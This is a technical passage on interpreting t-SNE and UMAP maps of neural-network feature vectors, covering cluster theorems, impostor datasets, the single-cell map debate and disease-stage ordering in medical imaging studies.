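The maps add little to simpler measures for detecting overfitting. The gap between training and test accuracy measures overfitting directly, and calculating it requires the same labels as colouring the maps. Loss curves plot training and validation error after each epoch, so they show when the gap starts to grow. Calibration is how well a network's probabilities match actual outcomes, so about 90% of the scans given a 90% chance of disease should be diseased. A network can become overconfident on new scans without any visible change in the map.

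A map coloured by the network's own predictions is even weaker evidence, because high and low predicted risks would separate on it even if the predictions were useless. In *A convolutional neural network-based model that predicts acute graft-versus-host disease*, Jo, Arai and colleagues (2023) mapped the network's output layer and coloured each patient by the network's risk score for this disease, a transplant complication in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body.

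Jo and colleagues tested generalisation separately, using the outcomes of 3,753 held-out patients. Among patients with scores in the highest tenth, 28.8% developed severe disease within 100 days, compared with 8.4% of those in the lowest tenth. This difference is evidence for the network's predictions that the map cannot provide.

The best reason to compare training and test data on a map is to find where the network fails to generalise, and for which patients. Suppose a network is 95% accurate on 1,000 test scans, and 30 of its 50 errors lie close together on a joint map. A researcher opens those 30 scans and finds that they all came from a portable scanner. If the test set contains 60 scans from that scanner, the network classifies only half of them correctly, compared with about 98% of the rest. A table of accuracy by scanner would show the same problem, but the researcher would first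 have to think of checking the scanner.

The chest-scan paper has a small example of this use. On its second dataset, the map drew attention to misclassified scans, particularly non-COVID-19 scans from the test set. The researchers can then examine those specific images, which is more useful than a general conclusion that the model generalises well.

The house-number maps led Rauber, Fadel and colleagues to improve the networks. The difference between bright and dark digits had split each class into two clusters, so they removed it by blurring the images slightly and converting them to outlines, then trained the networks again. Test accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the perceptron, or about 1,030 more images classified correctly, and by 0.65 points for the convolutional network. The neighbourhood hits on the test maps also rose, by 9.06 and 1.43 points.

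However, the researchers had noticed the two clusters on maps of test images and then measured the improvement on the same test set. The test images had influenced the design of the new networks, so the measured gains may be slightly too high. Researchers who use maps to find weaknesses can avoid this by mapping validation data and keeping the test set for the final measurement.

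## When a cluster in the map is a group in the data

Bright and dark digits formed separate clusters on the house-number maps, although nobody had labelled the photographs by brightness. Researchers value t-SNE partly because it can bring out such unlabelled clusters. In medicine, an unexpected cluster might be a new subtype of a disease or an artifact of t-SNE.

### Groups and islands

Here, a group is a cluster among the final-layer vectors, and an island is a cluster on the map with empty space around it. t-SNE may fail to show a group as an island, and it may also show an island where the vectors have no clear group. It could make one of these errors without the other, just as a medical test can catch every case of a disease and still give false alarms.

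Researchers define a cluster precisely in different ways. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) counts a group as fully visible if the distance between any two of its points on the map is at most half the distance from either one to any point outside the group. Two long parallel lines fail this test, although most people would see two clusters. If two islands lie close together and a third is far away, the map may pass the test both as three groups and as two, so the grouping is not always unique.

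Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, use a looser definition that does not require a gap between clusters. They call data well clusterable if there is a way to divide the points so that high affinities are much more common within the parts than between them.

### When groups must produce islands

Linderman and Steinerberger proved that early exaggeration pulls a group together on the map under three conditions:

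1. Every pair of points in the group has an affinity of at least 1/(10nm), where n is the total number of points and m is the number in the group.
2. For each point in the group, the sum of its affinities with the other members, multiplied by ηα, lies between 0.01 and 0.9. Here α is the exaggeration factor, and the t-SNE learning rate η absorbs the constant 4 in the gradient.
3. Every starting coordinate lies between −0.01 and 0.01.

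The width of the group on the map then shrinks exponentially until it is no more than

cη(α Σ pᵢⱼ + 1/n)

where c is a constant and the sum runs over the points outside the group. The limit is small if the group has very little affinity with the rest of the data.

The first condition is hard to meet. A point's affinities add up to about 1/n, so if they were spread evenly over the m members of its group, each would be about 1/(nm). Every pair in the group, including the two most distant members, must have at least a tenth of that affinity. At a perplexity of 30, most of the affinity of a point in a group of 1,000 is with a few dozen neighbours, so pairs on opposite sides of the group can easily fall below the required level.

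Shrinking alone does not guarantee separate islands, because two groups could shrink onto the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger consider this extremely unlikely when t-SNE starts from random positions. They infer that if the data are clustered and t-SNE shows k islands at a high exaggeration factor, the data contain exactly k groups. But this inference assumes that the data are clustered, which is often what a reader wants to learn from the map.

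To prove that the islands stay apart, Arora and colleagues tracked the centre of each group. The forces between members of the same group cancel when averaged, so only points outside the group can move its centre. If the groups are well separated, these outside forces are tiny, and each centre stays near its random starting position while the members close in around it. In this proof, the random start therefore determines which islands end up next to each other.

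Their theorem has two conditions on the shape of the data. For each group, let b be a squared distance within which every member has at least 51% of the other members. For some number γ above zero:

- the squared distance between any two members of the group is at least b/(1 + γ);
- the squared distance between points in different groups is at least 1 + γ log n times the larger of the two groups' values of b.

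The first condition holds with a small γ when the distances within a group are nearly equal, as in a round cloud in many dimensions. Suppose there are 10,000 points. If the closest pair in each group has a squared distance of 0.9b, γ is about 0.11, and points in different groups must be at least about 1.4√b apart. If the closest pair has a squared distance of 0.1b, γ is 9, and points in different groups must be at least about 9√b apart.

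For Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, the distance between centres required for t-SNE to separate them grows roughly as d^(1/4), while the radius of each cloud grows as d^(1/2). In 256 dimensions, the distance is 4 and the radius is 16, ignoring constants and logarithms. t-SNE can therefore separate clouds whose centres are much less than a radius apart. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with ten clouds whose centres are half a radius apart, which merge in a PCA plot but form ten separate clusters in the t-SNE map.

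The theorem also requires unusual settings. For two groups and 10,000 points, the exaggeration factor must be well above 3,700 and well below 10,000, compared with the usual 12. The proof covers only the exaggeration phase. The number of groups must also be small compared with the fifth root of the number of points, which is 10 for 100,000 points. Linderman and Steinerberger's conditions on the settings are closer to ordinary practice, since a factor of 12 and a learning rate of 200 satisfy them for up to roughly 20,000 points.

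Training data after neural collapse are the final-layer vectors most likely to meet the theorems' conditions on shape, because the spread within each class is tiny compared with the distances between classes. But the islands they form in the map only reproduce the training labels. Held-out data and unlabelled subgroups within a class are more interesting, but the theorems are less likely to apply to them.

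### Groups that t-SNE leaves hidden

Yang, Chen and Corander found five datasets that they judged well clusterable but whose t-SNE maps showed no major clusters.

| Dataset | Points | Numbers per point | Appearance of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 58,000 | 9 | One diamond of many small pieces |
| IJCNN, data from ten engines | 126,701 | 22 | One diamond of many small pieces |
| Tomoradar, radar profiles of forests | 120,024 | 8,192 | One diamond of many small pieces |
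| Flow cytometry, single cells | 1,000,000 | 17 | Nearly a single ball |
| Higgs, simulated particle physics | 11,000,000 | 28 | A tangled "hairball" |

They ran t-SNE for up to 10,000 iterations, ten times the default. On the three smallest datasets, they also tried perplexities from 10 to 150, lighter-tailed similarity curves for the map, and two other optimization methods, including opt-SNE. None of these changes revealed the major clusters.

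The new search methods usually lowered the mismatch that t-SNE minimises. But on all three datasets, a different technique, stochastic cluster embedding, showed the clusters clearly despite a higher mismatch. The fragmented maps therefore scored better on the t-SNE objective, so a more thorough search could not have fixed them.

These examples are weaker evidence that t-SNE hides groups separated by gaps, because the definition of "well clusterable" does not require gaps. Suppose 100,000 points evenly fill a square that is divided into quarters. More than 98% of the points have their five nearest neighbours in the same quarter, so the square would count as well clusterable, but a map that showed it as a single mass would be correct.

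Yang, Chen and Corander also checked the conditions of the two theorems. At a perplexity of 30, more than 92% of the pairs within groups failed Linderman and Steinerberger's affinity condition in two artificial datasets with curved clusters, as did 23% and 48% in two standard image collections. Even the MNIST digits that Linderman and Steinerberger used as an example did not fully meet it. The separation condition of Arora and colleagues failed in every dataset and for every value of γ that Yang, Chen and Corander tested.

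These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. t-SNE maps of MNIST often show recognisable clusters of digits even though the conditions fail. The theorems therefore explain only some of t-SNE's successes, and a map is not necessarily bad when a condition fails.

A single extra point can also hide groups. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE showed as two islands. When they added one point at the overall mean, the islands disappeared. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of about 1, two random points are about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the centre. The added point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and accounted for much of their affinity.

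They found a similar effect in 2,225 BBC news articles, which a language model had turned into vectors of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 such points halved the map's silhouette score for the five news topics. They chose the points' positions to damage the map, so the experiment does not show how often such damage happens by accident.

### Different data with the same map

The argument against reading islands as strong groups starts from the formula for affinities. Suppose every squared distance d² increases by the same constant C. Each Gaussian weight becomes

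exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The first factor is the same for every neighbour of a point, so it cancels when t-SNE divides by the sum of the weights. The affinities and their perplexity therefore stay the same, and the search selects the same bandwidth. The table adds 100 to the squared distances of the three neighbours used earlier to explain affinities.

| Squared distances | Distances | Farthest divided by nearest | Affinities with a bandwidth of 1 |
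|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 |
| 101, 104, 109 | 10.05, 10.20, 10.44 | 1.04 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 |

In the first row, one neighbour is three times as far away as another. In the second, all three neighbours are almost equally far away, but t-SNE receives exactly the same information as in the first.

Bergam and colleagues used this property to build what they call impostor datasets. From any dataset with a silhouette score of S for some division into groups, they can construct another with a score of 0.5S, 0.01S or any smaller positive fraction of S. The two datasets have exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. A map of two islands with a silhouette score of 1 could therefore come from vectors with a score of 0.9 or 0.01.

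They showed this with gene activity measurements from 2,638 single cells, each described by 50 numbers. The groups in the impostor dataset were much less separated than those in the real data, but the two maps looked almost the same.

The impostor adds the same amount to every squared distance, which leaves the order of neighbours unchanged, so each island still contains the points that resemble one another most. The map is therefore accurate about which scans are most alike, but misleading about how much two apparent subtypes differ.

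Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can even help t-SNE recover groups hidden by noise. If each vector gains 1,000 coordinates of independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, every squared distance rises by about 2,000, typically give or take 90, and t-SNE discards the common part of this increase. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. In their test with two Gaussian clouds, the maps barely changed as the number of dimensions rose from 250 to 4,000, although the distances became almost uniform.

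The exact construction is also limited for final-layer vectors, because adding a positive constant to all squared distances among n points produces a dataset that needs n − 1 dimensions. A set of 2,000 final-layer vectors with 256 numbers each therefore cannot be an exact impostor, though it could be an approximate one. Bergam and colleagues tested 1,000 points after reducing their dimensions with PCA. This breaks the exact cancellation, but datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar maps.

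The same property means that nearly identical data can produce very different maps. In a regular simplex, every pair of points is the same distance apart, as in an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. Shrinking any dataset and adding a constant to its squared distances can bring it close to a simplex without changing its map. Two datasets with quite different maps can therefore become almost identical to the same simplex, and so to each other.

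Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances between 200 points in a regular simplex by no more than 1%, and t-SNE produced very different shapes. They designed the changes to have that effect, so the result does not show how often random variation would do the same. But distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so small differences are important to the map.

### Outliers

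Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the widest empty strip between it and all the other points. They divide the strip's width by the diameter of the rest of the data, or by 1 if that diameter is less than 1. On a finished t-SNE map with many points, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27, however extreme the original outlier was. In practice, it was seldom above 0.2. The limit exists because a vector's affinities in the original data have a minimum total, while its affinities on the map fall towards zero as its point moves away from the others.

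Bergam and colleagues tested PCA and t-SNE on 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. The fraudulent records were outliers in the original data. PCA kept most of them apart from the rest, but t-SNE mixed them in with the others. A t-SNE map without outliers is therefore poor evidence that the data contain none.

### The dispute over single-cell maps

Biologists have argued about similar problems with real data from single-cell genomics, which measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Researchers often map the cells with t-SNE or a related method, UMAP, to look for cell types. Chari and Pachter (2023) argue in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that these maps distort the data so much that they hinder exploration.

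One study compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest neighbours in the gene data. It used the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The average distance was consistently above 0.7, and at 0.7 two lists share about 14 of their 30 cells. The maps also preserved little of the ranking of cell types by similarity to one another, with correlations of 0.4 or less.

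For their best-known argument, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network, Picasso, to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant while preserving distances as far as possible. They then measured how well the elephant, t-SNE and UMAP maps preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant scored about as well as the other two, and they concluded that the shapes on such maps are arbitrary.

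Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply only to this argument. They reproduced the scores but object that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. They added measures based on each cell's ten nearest neighbours. On the t-SNE and UMAP maps, more than 90% of a cell's neighbours had the same cell type, compared with less than 62% on the elephant-shaped map and on PCA plots. t-SNE and UMAP also kept more than 15% of the original nearest neighbours, compared with less than 5% for the elephant and PCA.

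The cell-type labels in these datasets came from earlier cluster analyses, so the comparison could have favoured methods that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated it on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

Their answer to the elephant argument is convincing. Cell types overlap heavily on the elephant and separate on the t-SNE maps, so measures that miss this difference can't be used to show that the two are equally arbitrary. But some of the other criticism still holds. In their own results, every method kept fewer than 40% of the original nearest neighbours. t-SNE seems to replace many of a cell's closest neighbours with other cells of the same type, so a cluster is better evidence than a point's exact position within it.

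The two sides also disagree about why clusters look more separate on the maps. Lause and colleagues found much higher silhouette scores on the maps than in the gene data. They suggest that distances in so many dimensions are a poor guide and may not be worth preserving. A less favourable reading, based on the theorem about impostors, is that the map exaggerates weak groups. The higher scores alone are not enough to tell which reading is right.

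Chari and Pachter raise a separate problem with using a map to confirm a cluster analysis. Common software gives the same network of nearest neighbours to both the clustering algorithm and the mapping method, so agreement between them is not independent evidence. Linderman and Steinerberger give a similar warning about spectral clustering, which finds groups from a matrix of affinities. With suitable settings, the early exaggeration phase of t-SNE behaves like a form of spectral clustering, so t-SNE and spectral clustering may agree only because they do nearly the same thing.

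Both sides accept that the maps distort distances and recommend checking conclusions in the original data, but they disagree about when to use a map. Chari and Pachter fear that researchers will adjust it until it confirms their expectations, and would use it only as a simplified illustration after the analysis. Lause and colleagues recommend maps for forming hypotheses, including ones about separate or outlying clusters. The results on outliers make t-SNE a risky choice for hypotheses about outlying clusters.

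Later work has not ended the dispute. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Snoeck, Bergam and Verma that any method using a fixed number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all datasets. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists exaggerated differences between clusters among the known faults of t-SNE and UMAP, and presents software that helps readers see the distortion in a map.

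### Clusters that researchers later explained

Some islands have led to findings because researchers tested an explanation for them. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues selected points from paired islands, looked at the photographs, and found that the islands in a pair differed in whether the digits were dark or light. They predicted that removing this difference would help the networks. When they trained the networks on outlines instead, accuracy rose and the paired islands disappeared.

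One unit in the last hidden layer also responded to only one of the two islands of 3s. That unit's output is one of the numbers in the final-layer vector, so this evidence does not depend on the distances between islands.

The gain in accuracy does not prove that brightness caused the split, because converting photographs to outlines also removes colour and some uneven lighting. A more specific test would reverse the brightness of each photograph and nothing else, then map the original and reversed images together. If brightness explains the islands, the reversed copy of a dark 3 should appear among the light 3s.

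Yang, Steinhardt and Hu could check their clusters more reliably because they knew the hidden classes in advance. In their experiment with CIFAR-10 classes merged into five pairs, they used t-SNE and a clustering algorithm to divide each pair in two. They then trained a linear classifier on the original final-layer vectors, using the ten resulting clusters as labels. It correctly classified more than 93% of test images into the ten true classes, about as many as a classifier trained with the true labels.

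They had to match the ten clusters to the class names and reported the best match, but choosing the best match can explain little of the result. If the division within each pair had been random, even the best match would have been right only about half the time. They also had to tell the algorithm to look for two clusters in each pair, whereas a researcher looking for unknown disease subtypes would not know how many to look for.

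Hidden classes separated in two types of network, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in a third, VGG. The separation was also weaker when the merged classes resembled each other. A network trained on broad categories from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, mixed bicycles with motorcycles but separated both from buses and trains. Two similar disease subtypes could therefore remain mixed even if the distinction matters to patients.

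Images can also form groups according to the hospital they came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large networks that turn images of tissue into vectors for use in many tasks. In all ten, images from the same medical centre tended to lie close together. In nine, an image's 200 nearest neighbours depended more on its medical centre than on its type of cancer.

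The paper also reports a robustness index, which is above 1 if an image's 50 nearest neighbours share its cancer type more often than its medical centre. Virchow2 was the only network to score above 1, at 1.2, while its predecessor Virchow scored 0.93. These measurements use the original vectors and the known source of each image, so they are direct evidence of the problem and don't rely on islands in the map. They do not show which difference between centres is responsible. Researchers could isolate the effect of the scanner by scanning the same tissue slides on two machines and comparing the vectors.

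A map can also fail to show patient information that the vectors contain. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* found no obvious pattern by sex or race in scatterplots of a disease-detection network's features, although a separate test detected both strongly. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* examined another chest X-ray network on images from 42,884 patients. PCA showed clear shifts between men and women, but differences between groups were generally harder to see with t-SNE.

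Researchers can look for such information without a map. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* describes a test that freezes a network trained to predict disease and trains a new output layer to predict age, race or sex. The network's final-layer vectors contained substantial information about all three, across several diseases and types of image. The same test could use hospital or scanner as the label.

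A successful prediction would show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to diagnose disease. In the study of disease-detection models, a second network was trained to predict sex and race as well as disease. Its features clearly separated patients by sex and race, but not along the direction that separated disease from health. To find out whether the hospital affects the diagnosis, researchers would need to change the hospital-related features of a scan but not the signs of disease, then check whether the diagnosis changes.

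## Maps that place patients in order of disease stage

Many diseases worsen gradually, so their stages may blend into a band on the map instead of forming separate clusters, with healthy people at one end and the most severely ill at the other. If each point is a different patient, the band shows the order of the stages but not how any one patient's disease progresses. Patients who will never get any worse could form the same band.

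### Cells and retinas in order

In *Reconstructing cell cycle and disease progression using deep learning*, Eulenberg, Köhler and colleagues (2017) first tried the idea on images of 32,266 Jurkat cells, a laboratory line of human T cells. The cells were growing out of step, so the sample contained every stage of the cell cycle. A cell grows in the G1 phase, copies its DNA in S and prepares to divide in G2. It then divides in four phases: prophase, metaphase, anaphase and telophase.

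The network received only images made with transmitted and scattered light, in which people can hardly tell G1, S and G2 apart. It learned to sort the images into seven cell-cycle phases, but its training included no information about the order of the phases. Each cell's final-layer vector had 336 numbers. On a three-dimensional t-SNE map of these vectors for held-out cells, the points formed a long cylinder with the phases in chronological order along its length. Anaphase and telophase were too rare to see. The other five phases could line up in 60 ways, ignoring direction, so the correct order is unlikely to be due to chance.

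The order probably comes from ambiguous images. A cell early in S looks much like one late in G1, so the network gives both labels some probability and the vector ends up between the two classes. Few cells look halfway between G1 and metaphase, so those classes stay apart. The network's errors fit this explanation. It was 79.40% accurate across the seven phases, and Eulenberg and colleagues found that most of the lost accuracy came from S cells labelled as G1 or G2. Merging G1, S and G2 into one class raised accuracy to 98.73%.

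The map also showed a small separate cluster of cells from G1, S and G2. Eulenberg and colleagues found broken cell walls and outgrowths in randomly chosen members, which they took as signs of dead cells. No label marked these cells as dead, and a software filter for debris and blurred images had missed them. They have no proper place in the stage order, because a cell can die at any point in the cycle.

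The second test used 30,000 photographs of retinas, graded as healthy, mild, medium or severe for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. On a map of 8,000 validation images, the four grades lay in order of severity and only neighbouring grades overlapped. Four grades can line up in only 12 ways, so this result is weaker evidence than the cell map.

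The points were slightly sparser between the healthy and mild grades. Eulenberg and colleagues argue that this is because healthy and mild retinas overlap less than the diseased stages overlap with one another, not because the data contain fewer patients there. If there were no overlap, they add, the healthy retinas would form a completely separate cluster.

### The check against DNA content

Eulenberg and colleagues also coloured the G1, S and G2 cells by their DNA content, which doubles during S. DNA content rose along the cylinder, and they concluded that the order was accurate in finer detail than the three labels give. DNA content can distinguish a cell that has just started copying its DNA from one that has nearly finished, although both are labelled S.

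However, the check is not fully independent. The cell images came from *Label-free cell cycle analysis for high-throughput imaging flow cytometry* (Blasi, Hennig and colleagues, 2016), which used one stain to measure DNA and another to mark dividing cells. The second stain does not separate G1, S and G2, so the labels for those phases must depend largely on the DNA stain. Blasi and colleagues considered it infeasible to assign individual cells to these phases accurately from one such stain, and did not try.

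A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose DNA content is spread evenly between one copy and two, and the labels divide the cells into three equal groups. Ranking the cells by label alone would give a correlation with DNA content of

1 − 1/3² ≈ 0.89

even if the order within each group were random. A strong gradient along the whole cylinder is therefore weak evidence of any order finer than the labels. It would be more informative to measure the correlation among S cells only.

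The supplement to the study reports the correlation between pseudotime and DNA content. Pseudotime is a position along a curve or network through the data, measured from a chosen starting point. *Oscillatory differentiation dynamics fundamentally restricts the resolution of pseudotime reconstruction algorithms* describes it as a proxy for true developmental time, since all the cells come from a single moment. Eulenberg and colleagues started from the cell with the least DNA, and found a correlation of 0.56 when they calculated pseudotime from the final-layer vectors and 0.021 when they used conventional image measurements, such as size and texture.

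The conventional measurements did contain the information, since a model that Blasi and colleagues trained to predict DNA content from them reached a correlation of about 0.90. Pseudotime analysis probably failed to recover it because other differences between the cells dominated the distances. Training on labels derived from the DNA stain made the relevant differences larger, which may explain much of the final-layer vectors' advantage.

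Light from the stain may also have leaked into the images. Eulenberg and colleagues found no sign of this in the Jurkat data, but when they switched off the instrument's ordinary light, its camera still recorded a faint signal from the fluorescent stains. The network could have used such a signal to read DNA content directly.

### The most severe stage out of order

Hu, Zhang and Li (2019), in *Study of the Application of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the retinopathy experiment with five grades and networks of a similar design. The added grade was proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, in which fragile new blood vessels grow. The table shows three of their networks, all mapped in three dimensions.

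| Network | Image width | Best validation accuracy | Order on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 pixels | 76.3% | Unclear |
| Larger first filters | 224 pixels | 80.9% | Healthy to severe in order, proliferative out of line |
| More layers | 224 pixels | 81.3% | Healthy to severe in order, proliferative next to moderate |

For the original network, continuity between the grades is not evident according to the text, but the grades are in the correct order according to the caption. The network's accuracy was unimpressive, because labelling every image healthy would have been correct for about 73.5% of the collection.

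Hu and colleagues attribute the misplaced grade to shared features, but their explanations are inconsistent. For the second network, they say that proliferative images have more in common with medium than with severe disease. For the third, they say that these images resemble normal and mild retinas more than severe ones. They don't identify the shared features in either case.

The shortage of severe and proliferative images may also have contributed. Only 873 of about 35,000 images were severe and 708 were proliferative, so the networks had few examples from which to learn how the two grades are related. The proliferative grade was out of order for two different networks, so an unlucky t-SNE run probably does not explain this. A doctor who used this map to judge severity could mistake the patients in most urgent need of treatment for moderate cases.

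### A severity score the network had not received

A map can also show an order among patients who share a very broad label. *Monitoring ICU Mortality Risk with A Long Short-Term Memory Recurrent Neural Network* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained on hospital records to predict whether an intensive-care patient would die within the next 12 hours. The network processed the previous 48 hours of records in eight blocks and summarised them in one vector. The researchers mapped these vectors with t-SNE and compared the positions with SAPS-II, a standard score that combines measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and urine output.

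Patients with high scores were concentrated in one corner of the map and those with low scores in the opposite corner. Yu and colleagues describe score and map position as highly correlated, but they show this only in a figure and give no correlation coefficient.

This check is more independent than the one with DNA content, because SAPS-II wasn't used in the training labels. The network never received the numerical values behind the score, but it did receive codes for abnormally high or low laboratory results and for vital signs that had prompted a warning. It therefore had rough versions of many of the same measurements. Both the score and the network's training target also concern how close a patient is to death. The agreement is good evidence that the map reflects severity, but it doesn't show that patients move from the low-score corner to the high-score corner as they deteriorate.

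### From stage order to disease progression

The argument from an ordered map to the course of a disease has four premises:

1. Patients at adjacent stages look more alike than patients at distant stages.
2. The network preserves this likeness in its final-layer vectors.
3. t-SNE preserves it on the map.
4. Likeness follows time, so patients who look alike are at nearby points on the same course.

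Eulenberg and colleagues themselves state the premise about adjacent stages, and say that pseudotime methods also fail if it is false. The premise is well supported in some diseases. In *Exploring the Latent Structure of AMD Severity Using Retinal Foundation Models*, Fineschi, Panic and colleagues (2026) studied age-related macular degeneration, which damages the centre of the retina. They used a network that others had trained on retinal photographs and clinical reports, and did not retrain it on disease stages.

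On a map made with UMAP, six levels of severity formed a continuous, overlapping gradient. The original vectors fit this pattern, with a distance between average vectors of 0.005 for levels 0 and 1, 0.024 for levels 4 and 5, and 0.127 for levels 0 and 5. The clinical reports may have mentioned severity, so the order may not come from the images alone.

A network trained for long enough on unordered labels may not preserve the similarity between disease stages. Papyan and colleagues found that class means become equally distant from one another late in training, which would leave mild disease as far from healthy as severe disease is. Some order may survive in the small remaining spread within each class, and held-out images usually collapse less. Longer training could still remove the stage order from a map of the same training images.

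Training a network on ordered labels can itself put the classes in order. Ma, Obuchi and Tanaka analysed this case in *Neural Collapse in Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression*, using a model in which the network can put each training vector anywhere. According to the summary of the theory in *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026), the class means fall on a line in order of rank. The model does not depend on the content of the images, so it would also predict a line if someone numbered the stages in the wrong order. An ordered map from a network trained on ordered labels is therefore poor evidence about the disease.

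t-SNE can preserve a stage order without preserving long distances, because overlaps between neighbouring stages hold the band together. If one overlap disappears, the band breaks and the position of the loose piece depends partly on the starting positions. Length along the band is not a measure of time either. t-SNE gives more room to stages with more points, so a brief stage could fill half the map if a clinic happened to recruit many patients in it.

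The link between similarity and time is the hardest to establish from a map, but researchers have tested it in cells. *DeepCycle reconstructs a cyclic cell cycle trajectory from unsegmented cell images* (Rappez, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2020) compared pseudotime, calculated from a network's vectors, with real progress through the cycle in 50 cells tracked from one division to the next. The rank correlation was 0.97. The researchers chose cells that divided twice, so the result applies only to cells that complete the cycle, not to those that have stopped dividing.

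Rappez and colleagues also point out that the band in the earlier Jurkat study was broken at cell division. A cell about to divide and its newly formed daughters lay at opposite ends of the band, although they are close together in time.

### Recovery and diseases with several routes

Ordering patients by disease stage does not show whether a patient is getting better or worse. The distance between a mild case and a severe one is the same in both directions, so a patient whose retina is healing may land in the same place as one whose retina is deteriorating.

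The number of patients at each stage is not enough to determine which direction patients move between stages. Suppose a clinic receives 100 new patients a year and its map shows 200 mild cases and 50 severe ones. At least three courses of disease would produce these numbers.

| Course of the disease | Average time with mild disease | Average time with severe disease |
|---|---|---|
| All patients arrive with mild disease and get worse | 2 years | 6 months |
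| All patients arrive with severe disease and improve | 2 years | 6 months |
| All arrive with mild disease; 90% recover and 10% get worse | 2 years | 5 years |

Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018), in *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots*, state the general problem for cells with the equation

∂c/∂t = −∇(cv) + Rc

where c is the density of cells in each state, v is their average velocity and R is the rate at which cells enter or leave. A snapshot reveals only c, so researchers have to assume R before they can calculate v. Even then, Weinreb and colleagues note, a snapshot cannot distinguish regular oscillations from random fluctuations. A disease with repeated relapses and remissions could therefore look like one with a steady decline.

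Some researchers build the direction of disease progression into the training. In *Directed Ordinal Diffusion Regularization for Progression-Aware Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) assume that retinopathy is effectively irreversible. During training, they link similar images only from a lower grade to an equal or higher one, and penalise the network if its predicted severity falls along a link. Their UMAP map shows the grades along a continuous path, whereas the map of an ordinary network was fragmented. They call this "compelling visual evidence" that the vectors now reflect irreversibility. But they had trained the network to respect the order of the grades, and the map could not show the direction of progression.

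Readers can make a different error when a disease has more than one route to its late stage. Macular degeneration has two late forms, one in which patches of the retina waste away and one in which abnormal blood vessels grow. On the map by Fineschi and colleagues, both forms lay largely in the region of the two highest severity levels. A reader who coloured the points only by severity would see one path to late disease, although patients can reach it in two ways that may need different treatments.

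The proliferative cases that Hu and colleagues found out of sequence might be a separate branch, but their map does not show whether those patients had passed through the severe grade. Pseudotime software does not solve this problem, because conventional methods struggle with both reversible changes and multiple branches, according to *Multiscale learning of gene network-driven phenotypic dynamics of single cells*.

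### Image quality and gaps in sampling

Differences in image quality can make a map appear to order patients by disease stage. Older people are more likely to have both macular degeneration and cataracts, and cataracts blur photographs of the retina. If photographs get blurrier as the disease gets worse, a network could arrange them by blur and the map would still look correct when coloured by severity. Fineschi and colleagues did not assess image quality, so the gradient in their map could partly reflect differences in quality.

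Colouring the map by image sharpness would be a useful first check. A researcher could also blur some healthy photographs and map them with the originals. If the blurred copies move towards the severe end, image quality accounts for at least part of the order.

Gaps are ambiguous for another reason. The density of vectors along a band is roughly

(patients per unit of severity) / (distance the vectors move per unit of severity)

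so a region is equally sparse if the clinic saw half as many patients there or if the vectors change twice as fast. Eulenberg and colleagues favour rapid change as the explanation for their sparse region, but they did not rule out sampling. Hu and colleagues make the same argument about a gap between mild and moderate disease, which they attribute to large changes in the retina. The two studies divided the disease into different numbers of grades, so their boundaries may not match exactly. Still, a gap that moves from one side of mild disease to the other is not a reliable sign of a natural boundary.

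A curve drawn across a gap between clusters doesn't show that the disease is continuous. In *Trajectory inference from single-cell genomics data with a process time model*, a standard program drew a trajectory through simulated data that contained only separate clusters.

To find the cause of a gap, researchers need a measure of severity that doesn't depend on the network, such as the number of lesions in each photograph. If few patients have intermediate numbers of lesions, sampling may explain the gap. If many do, but they all lie on one side of the gap or the other, the vectors change abruptly as severity increases. The training labels could still be responsible, because training a network to separate mild from moderate disease pushes apart even patients who fall just on either side of the boundary between the two grades.

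## Paths of individual patients through a map over time

Researchers draw a patient's path from a series of that patient's final-layer vectors, one for each time of measurement. Most examples come from intensive care, where monitors and laboratories add to a patient's record every hour. Unlike a stage order, a path shows change in one person's record. It may also show the course of the illness, depending on how the network turns the record into vectors.

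### One vector per hour

A recurrent network takes in a record one hour at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each hour to the next. A common type, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), updates the state as

hₜ = zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ + (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁

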